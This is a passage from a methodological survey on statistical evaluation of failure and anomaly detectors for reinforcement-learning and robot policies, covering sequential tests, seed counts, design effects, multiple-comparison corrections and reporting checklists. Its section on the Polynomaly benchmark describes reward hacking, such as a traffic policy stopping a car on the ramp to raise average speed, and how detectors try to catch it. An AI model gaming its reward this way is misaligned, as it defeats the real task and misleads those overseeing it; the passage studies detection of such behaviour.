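Another solution is to select on one set of episodes and measure on another. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares its selected policies with a reference policy that shares more information, using paired runs on fresh scenarios. It accepts a policy only if a lower confidence bound, corrected for the number of policies tested, shows that its success rate is at most 5 percentage points below the reference. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, because a small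 enough experiment will nearly always find none.

### Stopping early

Testing after each batch of robot trials and stopping once the difference is significant raises the risk of a false finding. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced looks at the data raise that risk to about 14%. Adding trials because the first result was almost significant also raises it. Sequential tests allow repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

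Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test that compares two policies on trials that either succeed or fail. The researcher chooses a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false finding, and STEP spreads that risk evenly over the trials. For each trial number, it computes which pairs of success counts justify stopping, so that two equally good policies would rarely reach one of them. On a towel-folding task where two versions of a policy succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, STEP reached a decision after 19 to 23 of the 50 trials the researchers had run with each policy, depending on the chosen maximum.

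Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence that the new policy is better. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials N-SCORE multiplies it by

1 + w × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen before the pair is run. The test stops in favor of the new policy if the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, each factor averages at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the researcher looks.

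The same method could compare two detectors as failures come in, scoring 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. With w fixed at 0.5, each failure that only the new detector catches multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each one that only the old detector catches halves it. The new detector would need to catch at least eight failures that the old one misses, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. McNemar's test requires only six, but the data can be tested only once.

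Graded scores can save more trials than early stopping alone. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 rollouts, STEP used 1,280 when scoring only success or failure, while N-SCORE used 598 when giving partial credit for completed steps. On real robots, with a budget of 500, STEP used 376 and N-SCORE used 286. A detector might be scored on how early it raises the alarm, but a higher average score would not show that it catches more failures.

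Arkhangelskiy also gained sensitivity by comparing the whole distribution of times that policies took to move an object. With at most 30 rollouts per object, he distinguished the policies in two of three closely matched pairs. A difference between two distributions does not mean that either policy is better overall.

### When a small experiment is enough

A single miss disproves the claim that a detector never misses, and a few failures can show that a detector is very weak, as ten would have for STAC on the object-covering task. Large differences between detectors also show up in a few trials, as they did between policies in the towel-folding experiment. Even an inconclusive pilot can show how often two detectors disagree, which researchers need to know to plan a larger experiment.

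The main argument for accepting small experiments is that real trials are expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a narrower interval for real performance. How much this helps depends on how well simulated results predict real ones. Researchers can also claim less. *VoLo* (2026) ran 42 real trials for each version of its system, found that the intervals overlapped heavily, and claimed no significant difference between the versions.

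The LBM Team, which ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With ten failures for each detector, a difference is significant only if the observed gap is at least 50 points. If the true rates are 90% and 70%, any significant result will show a gap at least 2.5 times the true one. Journals and conferences that favor significant results would mostly publish these exaggerated gaps.

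Small experiments are least useful for showing that an error rate is low. A detector with a false positive rate of 10% has a 35% chance of raising no false alarms in ten clean episodes, and one that misses 10% of failures has the same chance of catching all of the failures in a test with ten.

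## One trained controller or many

Episodes by the same policy have more in common than episodes by different policies, because they share the behavior the policy learned in training and usually also a detector fitted to its flights and a threshold set from them. Confidence intervals that treat all episodes as independent don't account for this similarity. How much that matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

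A company that trains one network, freezes it and copies it onto a thousand robots needs to know how often the detector will interrupt that network. The right sample is that network's own episodes, and policies the company won't deploy add nothing. The only variation that matters here is how much a single trained agent varies from one episode to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) points out that researchers often train several agents to account for chance in training, but that nobody had yet studied this variation between episodes.

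A paper that proposes a detector usually recommends it to people who will train their own policies, perhaps on the same task but from other seeds. As evidence for that recommendation, each training run is one observation, however many episodes the researchers record from it. Statisticians call the thing that is repeated independently the unit of replication, and the certainty of a result depends on the number of these units. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm that produces agents to a subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a hundred times measures that rat well but shows little about the subspecies.

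Most people would accept this distinction in principle. They disagree about how much policies trained in the same way differ in practice, and about whether it is worth training more of them to find out.

### From five seeds to a hundred

Most of the evidence comes from research on reward rather than on detectors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports training a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. When the ten runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look uneven by chance, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. The result was still worrying because, according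 to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how often results from a few training runs are misleading. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see how much the results varied. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The median score across games became stable only with 50 to 100 runs, and the larger sample suggested that one published comparison had ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Five runs on the full set of Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, so instead of asking everyone for 100 runs, they recommended reporting intervals computed by resampling runs, and an average that leaves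 out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

Later papers differ on how many runs are enough. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for comparing algorithms are unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and task, which would take 20 to 50 times more computing than usual. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most of them. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

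When Patterson and colleagues trained a common algorithm, DQN, on a small navigation task, about 5% of the runs turned out very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these, in which case the average looks too good and the spread too small. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. On Lunar Lander, some of the DQN policies flew away and kept flying until the time limit. An average that drops the worst quarter of runs hides such policies, and Patterson and colleagues advise against using it just to get by with fewer runs.

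The number of runs needed to compare two methods follows from the same power calculation as for trials, with the variance between seeds in place of the variance between episodes. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts this at about 100 seeds per method for a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 for a gain of 5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It warns against using the variation among test questions for σ, since that says nothing about what another training run would do.

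*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies from three seeds with each of two reward objectives and measured an effect it calls behavioral dependence. The effect was statistically significant in every run, but with one of the objectives it was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds. A researcher with a single run could have reported a significant effect of either sign.

Repeating a training run from the same seed doesn't show how much trained controllers vary. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs from one seed produced identical networks, while final rewards varied by about 7% across runs from five different seeds. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to computer security, and 38 of them did not discuss multiple training runs.

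On real robots, variation between episodes can be large enough to hide any difference between seeds. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket and tested them in blocks of ten attempts. Two blocks with the same trained policy differed by two successes on average. With ACT policies, results varied no more between seeds than they would between repeated tests of a single policy, which supports the view that extra training runs are often a waste. But with Diffusion Policy trained on 100 demonstrations, one run succeeded in none of 20 attempts and the other in six of ten. If the two runs were equally good, a split that extreme would have a probability of about 0.0004.

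### Eight policies and 200 episodes

Suppose a researcher trains eight lander policies from different seeds, fits a detector to each, and flies 25 clean episodes with each. The detectors raise 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 9 and 1 false alarms, a total of 14 in 200 episodes, for an FPR of 7%. Treating the episodes as independent trials gives a 95% interval of roughly 4–11%.

The seventh policy raised nine false alarms, an FPR of 36%, which makes that interval hard to believe. If all eight policies had a true FPR of 7%, the chance that any of them would raise nine or more false alarms would be about one in 4,000. The policies evidently differ, so a ninth might have an FPR as high as the seventh's.

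If each policy counts as one observation, the data are eight FPRs, which are 0%, 4%, 0%, 8%, 0%, 4%, 36% and 4%. Their mean is still 7%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and a standard error of 12/√8, or 4.3 points. With eight observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 10 points and the interval reaches about 17%. The lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for an FPR and shows that the method is poorly suited to such lopsided data.

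Alternatively, the researcher can resample by policy, drawing eight policies at random from the eight, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps all 25 episodes of each drawn policy and computes the average FPR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval, here about 1.5–16%. Resampling single episodes would ignore their grouping by policy and produce the narrow interval again. However, resampling by policy can't account for policies that the researcher never trained, and Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow with only three runs. In the example, a third of the resamples leave out the seventh policy. If training had not produced that policy, the interval would have been misleadingly narrow.

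None of these averages describes the single policy a company would deploy. If the company deploys the third policy, which raised no false alarms in its 25 episodes, the interval for the FPR is 0–14%. If it deploys the seventh, the interval is 18–57%, so the average of 7% is badly misleading. A company that picks the third policy because it raised no false alarms needs new episodes to measure that policy's FPR, since some policies will raise none by luck.

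For people who will train their own policies, the range across policies can be more useful than the average. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a stated share of all policies. A simple version takes the worst of n policies as the limit and concludes, with 95% confidence, that at least a share of 0.05^(1/n) of future policies will be no worse. With eight policies that share is only 69%, even if the researcher has measured each policy's FPR exactly. Covering 90% of future policies takes 29 training runs.

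### How much 25 episodes are worth

Survey statisticians call the cost of sampling in groups the design effect. It is the number by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. If each policy supplies m episodes, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two episodes of the same policy. If ρ is zero, the policies are interchangeable and all the episodes count in full. If ρ is one, every episode of a policy has the same outcome, and 25 episodes are worth no more than one.

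In the example, treating the episodes as independent gives the average FPR a variance of 0.07 × 0.93/200, or 0.00033. The spread of the eight rates gives 0.0018. The design effect is 5.6, so the 200 episodes carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Solving for ρ gives 0.19, so even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when each policy flies many episodes.

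Running unlimited episodes on the same eight policies would reduce the margin of error only from about 10 percentage points to 9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few policies. Keeping the total at 200 episodes but spreading them over 40 policies, with five each, would reduce it to about 5 points.

Some of the spread between policies may come from their thresholds. If each policy gets its own threshold, set at the highest score in 20 clean episodes, the true FPRs will have a standard deviation of 4.5 points even if all the policies fly identically. A researcher can check this by recalibrating several times on one policy. A claim about the whole method doesn't require separating threshold differences from policy differences, because anyone who adopts the method will also have to calibrate once.

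Episodes can also be grouped by robot or by day. Even with a frozen policy, a detector may raise more false alarms on one robot than on another, or on a dark afternoon. A company that runs all its tests on one robot in one day cannot estimate how the false alarm rate varies across robots and days, just as a paper with one training run cannot estimate how it varies across policies.

### Polynomaly

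In the examples so far, the detector judges episodes produced by a policy, but in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) it must judge the policy itself. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in its reward to score well while doing badly at the real task. One policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The reward is the average speed of traffic, and the policy learns to stop the car on the ramp, which lets the cars on the highway move faster but means the stopped car's passengers never arrive.

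The Polynomaly benchmark contains four tasks in traffic simulators and one in an epidemic simulator, where the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing rules. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked, and has to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. At regular intervals, it compares the probabilities that the trusted policy and the tested policy give to each action in the same situation. A policy's score summarizes these differences, for example as their average, over five rollouts in the traffic tasks or 32 in the epidemic task.

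Each policy has one score, so the sample size is the number of policies, which ranges from 10 to 23 per task. The table below covers the detector that averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The AUROC and the best F1 come from the published tables, and the other figures are calculated from them. The p-value is the one-sided probability that a score unrelated to the labels would rank at least as many pairs correctly as the detector did.

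| Task | Problematic policies | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC | p-value | Best F1 | F1 from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, acceleration underpenalized | 7 of 10 | 17 of 21 | 0.810 | 0.09 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 47 of 63 | 0.746 | 0.06 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed instead of travel time | 7 of 23 | 59 of 112 | 0.527 | 0.43 | 0.583 | 0.467 |
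| Bottleneck, lane changes underpenalized | 9 of 12 | 24 of 27 | 0.889 | 0.03 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 19 of 42 | 0.452 | 0.64 | 0.706 | 0.632 |

On this task, which has only seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, a random score would have a 9% chance of reaching an AUROC of at least 81%. The two labels can be ordered in 120 ways, and 11 of those rank 17 or more of the 21 pairs correctly. The best F1, which is already optimistic because it uses the best threshold, equals what a detector would get by flagging every policy.

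The small number of acceptable policies also makes the FPR almost impossible to measure. With only three, the measured FPR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 71%. Recording a thousand more rollouts of each policy would make the scores more exact, but there would still be 21 pairs.

Pan and colleagues tested two more detectors on the same tasks. The best result of all 15 combinations was 37 of 42 pairs on the epidemic task, from a detector that uses the range of the differences over a rollout instead of their average. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.011. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests would lower the threshold to 0.003, so none of the results is convincing alone. Pan and colleagues present the detectors as baselines for others to improve on, and conclude that each does poorly on at least one task.

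Pan and colleagues produced the policies in each task by varying network size, because larger networks tended to hack the reward, so the policies are also not repeated runs of one training recipe. The trusted policy was always a small or medium network. A detector that picked up only the effects of network size on a policy's actions might therefore separate the reward-hacking policies from the others fairly well without detecting reward hacking itself. Training several networks of each size would help to distinguish the effects of size from those of reward hacking, especially if some large networks behaved well and some small ones badly.

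The labels may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. One author labelled the policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out those that seemed ambiguous. All the scores in a task also depend on a single trusted policy. If that policy has an unusual driving style, every other policy will look suspicious, and testing more policies won't reveal the cause.

### Ten policies for each task

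In their later study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each of six simulated tasks: the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), three walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They fixed the ten seeds in advance and kept every policy, regardless of how well it performed. For each policy they recorded new flights, fitted all 15 detectors and set new thresholds, so each training run was a repetition of the whole procedure.

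The study aimed to test a new detector, ACTI, based on an idea from the physics of irreversible processes. An irreversible event, such as a collision, should look different forwards and backwards in time. One network predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a second infers the current state from the next state and the action. ACTI compares the likelihoods that the two networks assign to the observed change. The score is how far the result is from its usual value at that timestep, averaged over the last 20 timesteps.

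Mittag and colleagues chose the faults and their strengths before looking at any detector's results. They used a pilot policy to try nine kinds of fault on six tasks, checking whether each fault had a stable effect that could be set to five distinct levels. Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed. The main results use the only four faults that passed on all six tasks: noise on the readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. Choosing faults this way prevents researchers from picking the ones that suit their own detector, but here it also excluded some of the hardest, such as delayed readings.

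They also declared in advance that they would compare ACTI with PEDM, with a version of ACTI that ignores the action, and with a version that uses only the forward network. All AUROCs were matched-time comparisons. They averaged each policy's results over faults and strengths, then resampled policies within each task to get the intervals.

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
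| ACTI minus PEDM | 0.041 | 0.037 to 0.044 |
| ACTI minus the version without actions | 0.010 | 0.008 to 0.011 |
| ACTI minus the forward-only version | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 |

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958. But the backward network, the study's main idea, made no detectable difference to AUROC. The forward-only version had a slightly better AUPRC and raised alarms about two timesteps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. If they had compared ACTI only with other people's detectors, they would have wrongly credited the backward network for its performance.

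They tested the differences with a sign-flip test. If two detectors are equally good, the difference between them on any one policy is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the observed average difference with the averages obtained by randomly flipping the signs. Having only a few runs severely limits this test, as it does McNemar's. If five policies all favor one detector, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.06, however large the difference, while with ten it can fall to 0.002.

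In an earlier pilot, ACTI, the version with actions, beat the version without them by 0.09 in AUROC. In the main study the advantage was 0.010. The pilot used one policy and compared late timesteps with early ones in the same episode, while the main study used ten policies and compared timesteps at matched times. The change in scoring rule may well explain most of the drop. In the null test on clean episodes, ACTI's score separated late timesteps from early ones and the other version's score did not, so drift alone could have raised ACTI's AUROC in the pilot. Scoring the pilot policy by matched time, or the ten policies by the old rule, would show how much each change contributed.

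The published intervals give a more direct estimate of how much policies differ. An interval for the mean of ten policies is about 1.24 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 1.24 gives the approximate standard deviation between policies.

| Detector and task | Mean AUROC | 95% interval | Standard deviation between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, Acrobot | 0.904 | 0.901–0.906 | 0.004 |
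| PEDM, lunar lander | 0.885 | 0.873–0.899 | 0.02 |
| Distance from normal, lunar lander | 0.753 | 0.730–0.780 | 0.04 |
| Lyapunov divergence, lunar lander | 0.656 | 0.605–0.715 | 0.09 |
| Distance from normal states and actions, HalfCheetah | 0.877 | 0.798–0.938 | 0.11 |

For PEDM on Acrobot, testing one policy would have given practically the same answer as testing ten. For the detector in the last row, testing a single policy could easily have given an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.98. Both positions are therefore right about some detectors and tasks, and a researcher with only one policy can't tell which case applies.

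This variation makes the group's earlier lander results less certain, since they came from one policy. In those results, PEDM had a higher matched-time AUROC than the sliding-window statistics (0.87 against 0.84). With ten policies, PEDM had the lower AUROC on the lander (0.885 against 0.913). The two studies used different sets of faults, which could also explain the change.

Ten policies per task support claims about new policies for those six tasks, but not about new tasks. ACTI's advantage over PEDM ranged from 0.007 on Humanoid to 0.104 on Breakout. Treating the six tasks as the sample widens the interval for the average advantage from 0.037–0.044 to about 0.004–0.08. That calculation is rough because the tasks were not chosen at random, but it shows that six tasks provide little evidence about a new one. All six tasks are also simulated.

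### A hundred language models

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested a detector on far more policies than Pan and colleagues or Mittag and colleagues did. The detector is for language models refined by reinforcement learning, where the policy chooses words rather than engine commands. Some companies promise not to train on documents that customers upload. To check this, an auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and, whenever the marker is present, gives good ratings to answers that contain an odd signature. If the company trains on the documents, its next model should be slightly more likely to produce the signature when the marker is present. The score is the average increase in the signature's log-probability over many test documents.

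For each of two sets of documents, Chen and colleagues report training 50 models that kept the promise and 50 that broke it. They gave each model its own random seed and division of the documents, and set the detector's threshold at the 90th percentile of the honest models' scores. The detector caught 67% of the dishonest models on the first set (interval 33–77%) and 60% on the second (interval 43–71%).

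These intervals are wide for so many models, even though they cover the middle 90% of the bootstrap results instead of the usual 95%. With a threshold fixed in advance, 50 dishonest models would give a 90% interval of about 55–77%. Estimating the threshold from the sample hardly changes the upper limit but reduces the lower one to 33%. Only about five of the 50 honest models score above the threshold, so if a resample includes more of these high scorers, the threshold rises and many dishonest models fall below it.

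The sample for the first set may also have been smaller than the 50 models reported in the main text. A rate of 67.0% isn't possible with 50 models, because 33 would be 66% and 34 would be 68%. An appendix that repeats the result gives 30 models per group, and 20 out of 30 is 66.7%.

The detection rate hardly changed when Chen and colleagues lowered the false positive rate from 10% to 1%. They conclude that some of the dishonest models had absorbed the signature strongly, while others were indistinguishable from honest ones. With a single dishonest model, they would have seen either a clear success or a complete failure, and testing that model on more documents would only have made them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

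In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. Detectors used the models' internal activations to identify the faulty answers. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the model. But if each model was trained only once per dataset, the difference could partly come from those particular training runs.

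### When retraining costs too much

A lander policy takes minutes or hours to train, so there is little excuse for training only one. Training a large robot policy from scratch a second time may be infeasible, and the simplest solution then is to make a narrower claim. A result from one policy can show how a detector performs on that policy, and it can disprove a claim that the detector always works.

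Researchers often have the resources to repeat part of the training. Many robot policies begin as a large pretrained model that a team fine-tunes for its own task. Fine-tuning from several seeds shows how much that stage matters, and Cowling did this for two pretrained models. Policies fine-tuned from the same model share its pretraining, so differences between them probably understate the differences between fully independent policies.

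Snapshots saved at different points of one run are a poor substitute for separate training runs. They share the same starting weights and most of the same experience, so they can agree with each other even when a new run would differ from all of them. *What Broke & Why* warns against using fluctuation during a run to estimate the spread between seeds.

A team could also study the variation using models that take little compute to train. Chen and colleagues were able to use so many models because theirs were small, with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. A team could likewise test its detector on dozens of small simulated policies and one large real one. The small policies would show whether the method tends to be erratic, but the team would have to assume that it is no more erratic on large ones.

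A team that can afford a few runs has to decide how many episodes to record from each. If a training run costs as much as C episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per policy is

m = √(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

A lander policy trains for 210,000 timesteps, the equivalent of at least 420 full episodes. With the correlation of 0.19 from the example, the formula gives about 42 episodes per policy. If training took ten times as long, it would give about 134. Because this number grows only with the square root of training length, even long training rarely justifies running thousands of episodes from one policy, unless that policy is the one going into service.

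Even two or three runs are better than one, provided that the interval reflects the small number of runs. Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier for a 95% interval as 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten. For example, three policies with FPRs of 2%, 5% and 8% have an average of 5% and an interval that extends up to 12%. As with episodes, comparing two detectors on the same policies often gives a clearer result than testing each on a separate set.

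## How to report detection rates

Readers need much the same facts to check a detector's results whether the team judges it by ranking, by a threshold set from normal episodes, or by a threshold set from known failures.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| What counts as normal and as anomalous, and when an anomaly starts and ends | The same alarm can be correct under one definition and false under another. |
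| The number of training runs, episodes and anomalies used for fitting, validation, calibration and testing | These numbers show whether the sets were separate and how precise the rates can be. |
| The threshold rule, and whether the team fixed it before testing | A threshold chosen on the test data makes the error rates look too low. |
| False alarms and misses as counts with intervals, naming the unit | Readers can recalculate a rate from "1 of 20 clean episodes" but not from "95% accuracy". |
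| Delay, including failures that set off no alarm | An average over detected failures hides the missed ones. |
| Results for each fault and each policy | An average can hide a fault that the detector never catches or a policy that it constantly interrupts. |
| Discarded policies and episodes, with reasons | Leaving out awkward cases can improve almost any result. |
| The number of detectors and settings tried | The best of twenty tries looks good partly by luck. |

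Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give enough detail for a reader to find a likely weakness. Their detector scores a robot policy's internal activations, and they set its threshold so that a small, fixed share of successful episodes would cause a false alarm. Those episodes also trained the detector, so new successes will probably set off more alarms than that. A reader could not have found this weakness from an AUROC alone. They also report the counts from one small test, in which the detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. From these counts, a reader can calculate exact intervals of 39–94% for the detection rate and 0.3–53% for the false-positive rate.

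The same detector can be used with different threshold rules, so its name doesn't identify the rule. For FIPER, Römer and colleagues compared several types of threshold and two ways of combining its two scores. When both scores had to be high to raise an alarm, a threshold that varied over time gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning. When one high score was enough, they recommended a constant conformal threshold, because alarms are raised more readily when only one score has to be high.

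For real robots, a paper should also report how many robots, operators and days the trials involved. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break.

### Planning the comparisons

A study of fifteen detectors has 105 possible pairs, so testing them all would probably produce several false findings. A team can avoid this by naming in advance the few comparisons its conclusions will depend on. Mittag and colleagues named three in advance for ACTI.

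Even three tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction but can detect more real differences. It takes the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% divided by the number of comparisons still to be tested, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the thresholds are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences are significant. The Bonferroni correction uses 0.017 for every test, so only the first is significant.

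| p-value | Limit | Significant? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes | 0.012 |
| 0.020 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Yes | 0.040 |
| 0.030 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Yes | 0.040 |

The Bonferroni correction would apply the limit of 0.0167 to all three p-values, and only the first result would be significant. Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its limit. If the second had been 0.028, above its limit of 0.025, the third result would not have been significant either, although 0.030 is below 0.05. The adjusted p-values are the original ones multiplied by 3, 2 and 1, raised where necessary so that none is smaller than the one before it, which is why the last is 0.040 rather than 0.030.

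The method keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. If k of the comparisons involve no real difference, then at least k comparisons remain when the method reaches the first of these, so the limit is at most 0.05/k. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the k comparisons to have a p-value of 0.05/k or less, and the probability of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

The team also has to decide which tests to correct together. Mittag and colleagues corrected their three comparisons separately for each of four measures: AUROC, AUPRC, FPR at 95% TPR and delay. On AUPRC, the forward-only version beat ACTI with an adjusted p-value of 0.0076. Correcting all twelve tests together would raise this to about 0.03, which is still significant, and would not change any of the other conclusions.

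The strength of the faults can affect a comparison as much as the choice of detectors. At the weakest of five levels of fault strength, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, but at the higher levels the gap was only 0.01–0.02. A team that chose the level after seeing these scores could make its detector's lead look large or small.

Mittag and colleagues prevented this by setting the levels on their pilot policy before running any detector. They tried each fault at many strengths, from 20 starting seeds, and measured how much the data changed. For a sensor fault, this could be how far the readings moved from those of the matching clean flight. They set five levels at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. The levels are only approximate for other policies, since a fault that barely disturbs the pilot policy may badly disturb another.

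They also disclosed that they had lowered the minimum number of usable faults per task from six to four when the screening showed that six was unachievable. They hadn't yet run any detectors, so the change could hardly have been an attempt to favor ACTI.

The plan should include a null test on clean data, to show whether scores drift without a fault. Mittag and colleagues added two checks for programming errors. They injected zero-strength faults and confirmed that the recordings matched the clean ones exactly. They also shuffled the recorded actions and confirmed that the scores of a detector that ignores actions didn't change.

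### Published guidance

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues) requires one row of results for each combination of detector and fault. Each row shows whether the fault acted during the flight or only in the recording. It then gives three versions of AUROC (late against early timesteps, the same figure adjusted for the null test, and matched-time), FPR at 95% TPR, F1, delay, and segment precision and recall. The segment measures count each unbroken run of alarms as one detection. OOD-RL-Bench also requires documentation of the number of flights, the fault's starting time, the random seeds, the software versions, the policy used and the method for computing intervals.

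With AUROC and delay side by side, a reader can see at once that PEDM ranked timesteps well but raised its alarms late.

However, the row leaves out false alarms at the threshold in use, although the benchmark measures them separately on clean flights. It also leaves out the threshold rule. PEDM used a different rule from most other detectors, so its delays aren't strictly comparable with theirs. The guidance also doesn't ask for more than one trained policy.

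The most detailed checklist comes from computer networking. Anjum (2026), in *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, proposes rules for detectors that watch data from networks and servers. The August 2026 version requires authors to state:

- which data they evaluated, what share was anomalous, and how they treated the recovery period after a fault
- the length of the time window for each decision
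- how they chose the threshold, and whether they used labelled anomalies to do so
- AUROC, AUPRC, precision, recall and F1, with their spread over repetitions
- the F1 for flagging everything
- the share of faults detected at least once
- the exact version of the dataset.

The list doesn't include the FPR, but a reader can calculate it. If π is the share of anomalous windows in the test, then

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π).

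If 40% of windows are anomalous and precision and recall are both 90%, the false positive rate is 6.7%. Readers can use this rate and the recall to estimate precision in service, where anomalies are usually rarer.

Anjum's document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They expire after six months at most, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as "work in progress". An IETF working group has adopted three related documents, but this one is one author's proposal, intended only as information.

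The September revision, *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026), covers detectors of any type and bans point adjustment. It recommends reporting the distribution of delays and the share of faults detected within a stated time. It also corrects some of the evidence in the August version, which reported that one detector did well with 30-second windows but no better than chance with 10- or 60-second ones. According to the revision, that result came from a small side study, and the same detector had an AUROC of 0.776 with 60-second windows in the main study. Anyone who follows the draft should therefore say which version they used.

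Medicine has more established guidance. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, appeared in 2003, and its 2015 version has 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these include the cutoff for a positive result, the treatment of missing results, confidence intervals, and whether the people reading the test knew the patient's true condition. The last item suggests that in robot studies, people who label episodes as failures shouldn't see the detector's alarms first. Reporting became more complete after STARD's release, though the checklist may not have been the cause. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI systems.

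### A model report

Suppose a team tests a new detector on a simulated lander and summarizes the results like this:

> The detector catches 90% of faults with no false alarms and has an AUROC of 0.94. It outperforms the baseline, which catches 80%, and raises the alarm after only 9 timesteps on average.

All these numbers could be correct and still come from the best of three policies. A fuller report of the same invented experiment might read:

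> Four training runs, with seeds fixed in advance, produced four policies. One never learned to land and was excluded under a rule written before training. Each of the others flew 30 fault-free flights for fitting, 20 for calibration and 20 for testing, plus 10 test flights with a dead sensor and 10 with a stuck engine. The threshold for each policy was the highest score in its calibration flights. The averaging window was the best of four tried on a separate pilot policy. A fault counts as detected if an alarm follows it before the flight ends.

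| Policy | False alarms on clean flights | Dead sensors caught | Stuck engines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 6 of 60 (10%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 95% interval, with each policy as one observation | 0–43% | 82–100% | 0–100% |

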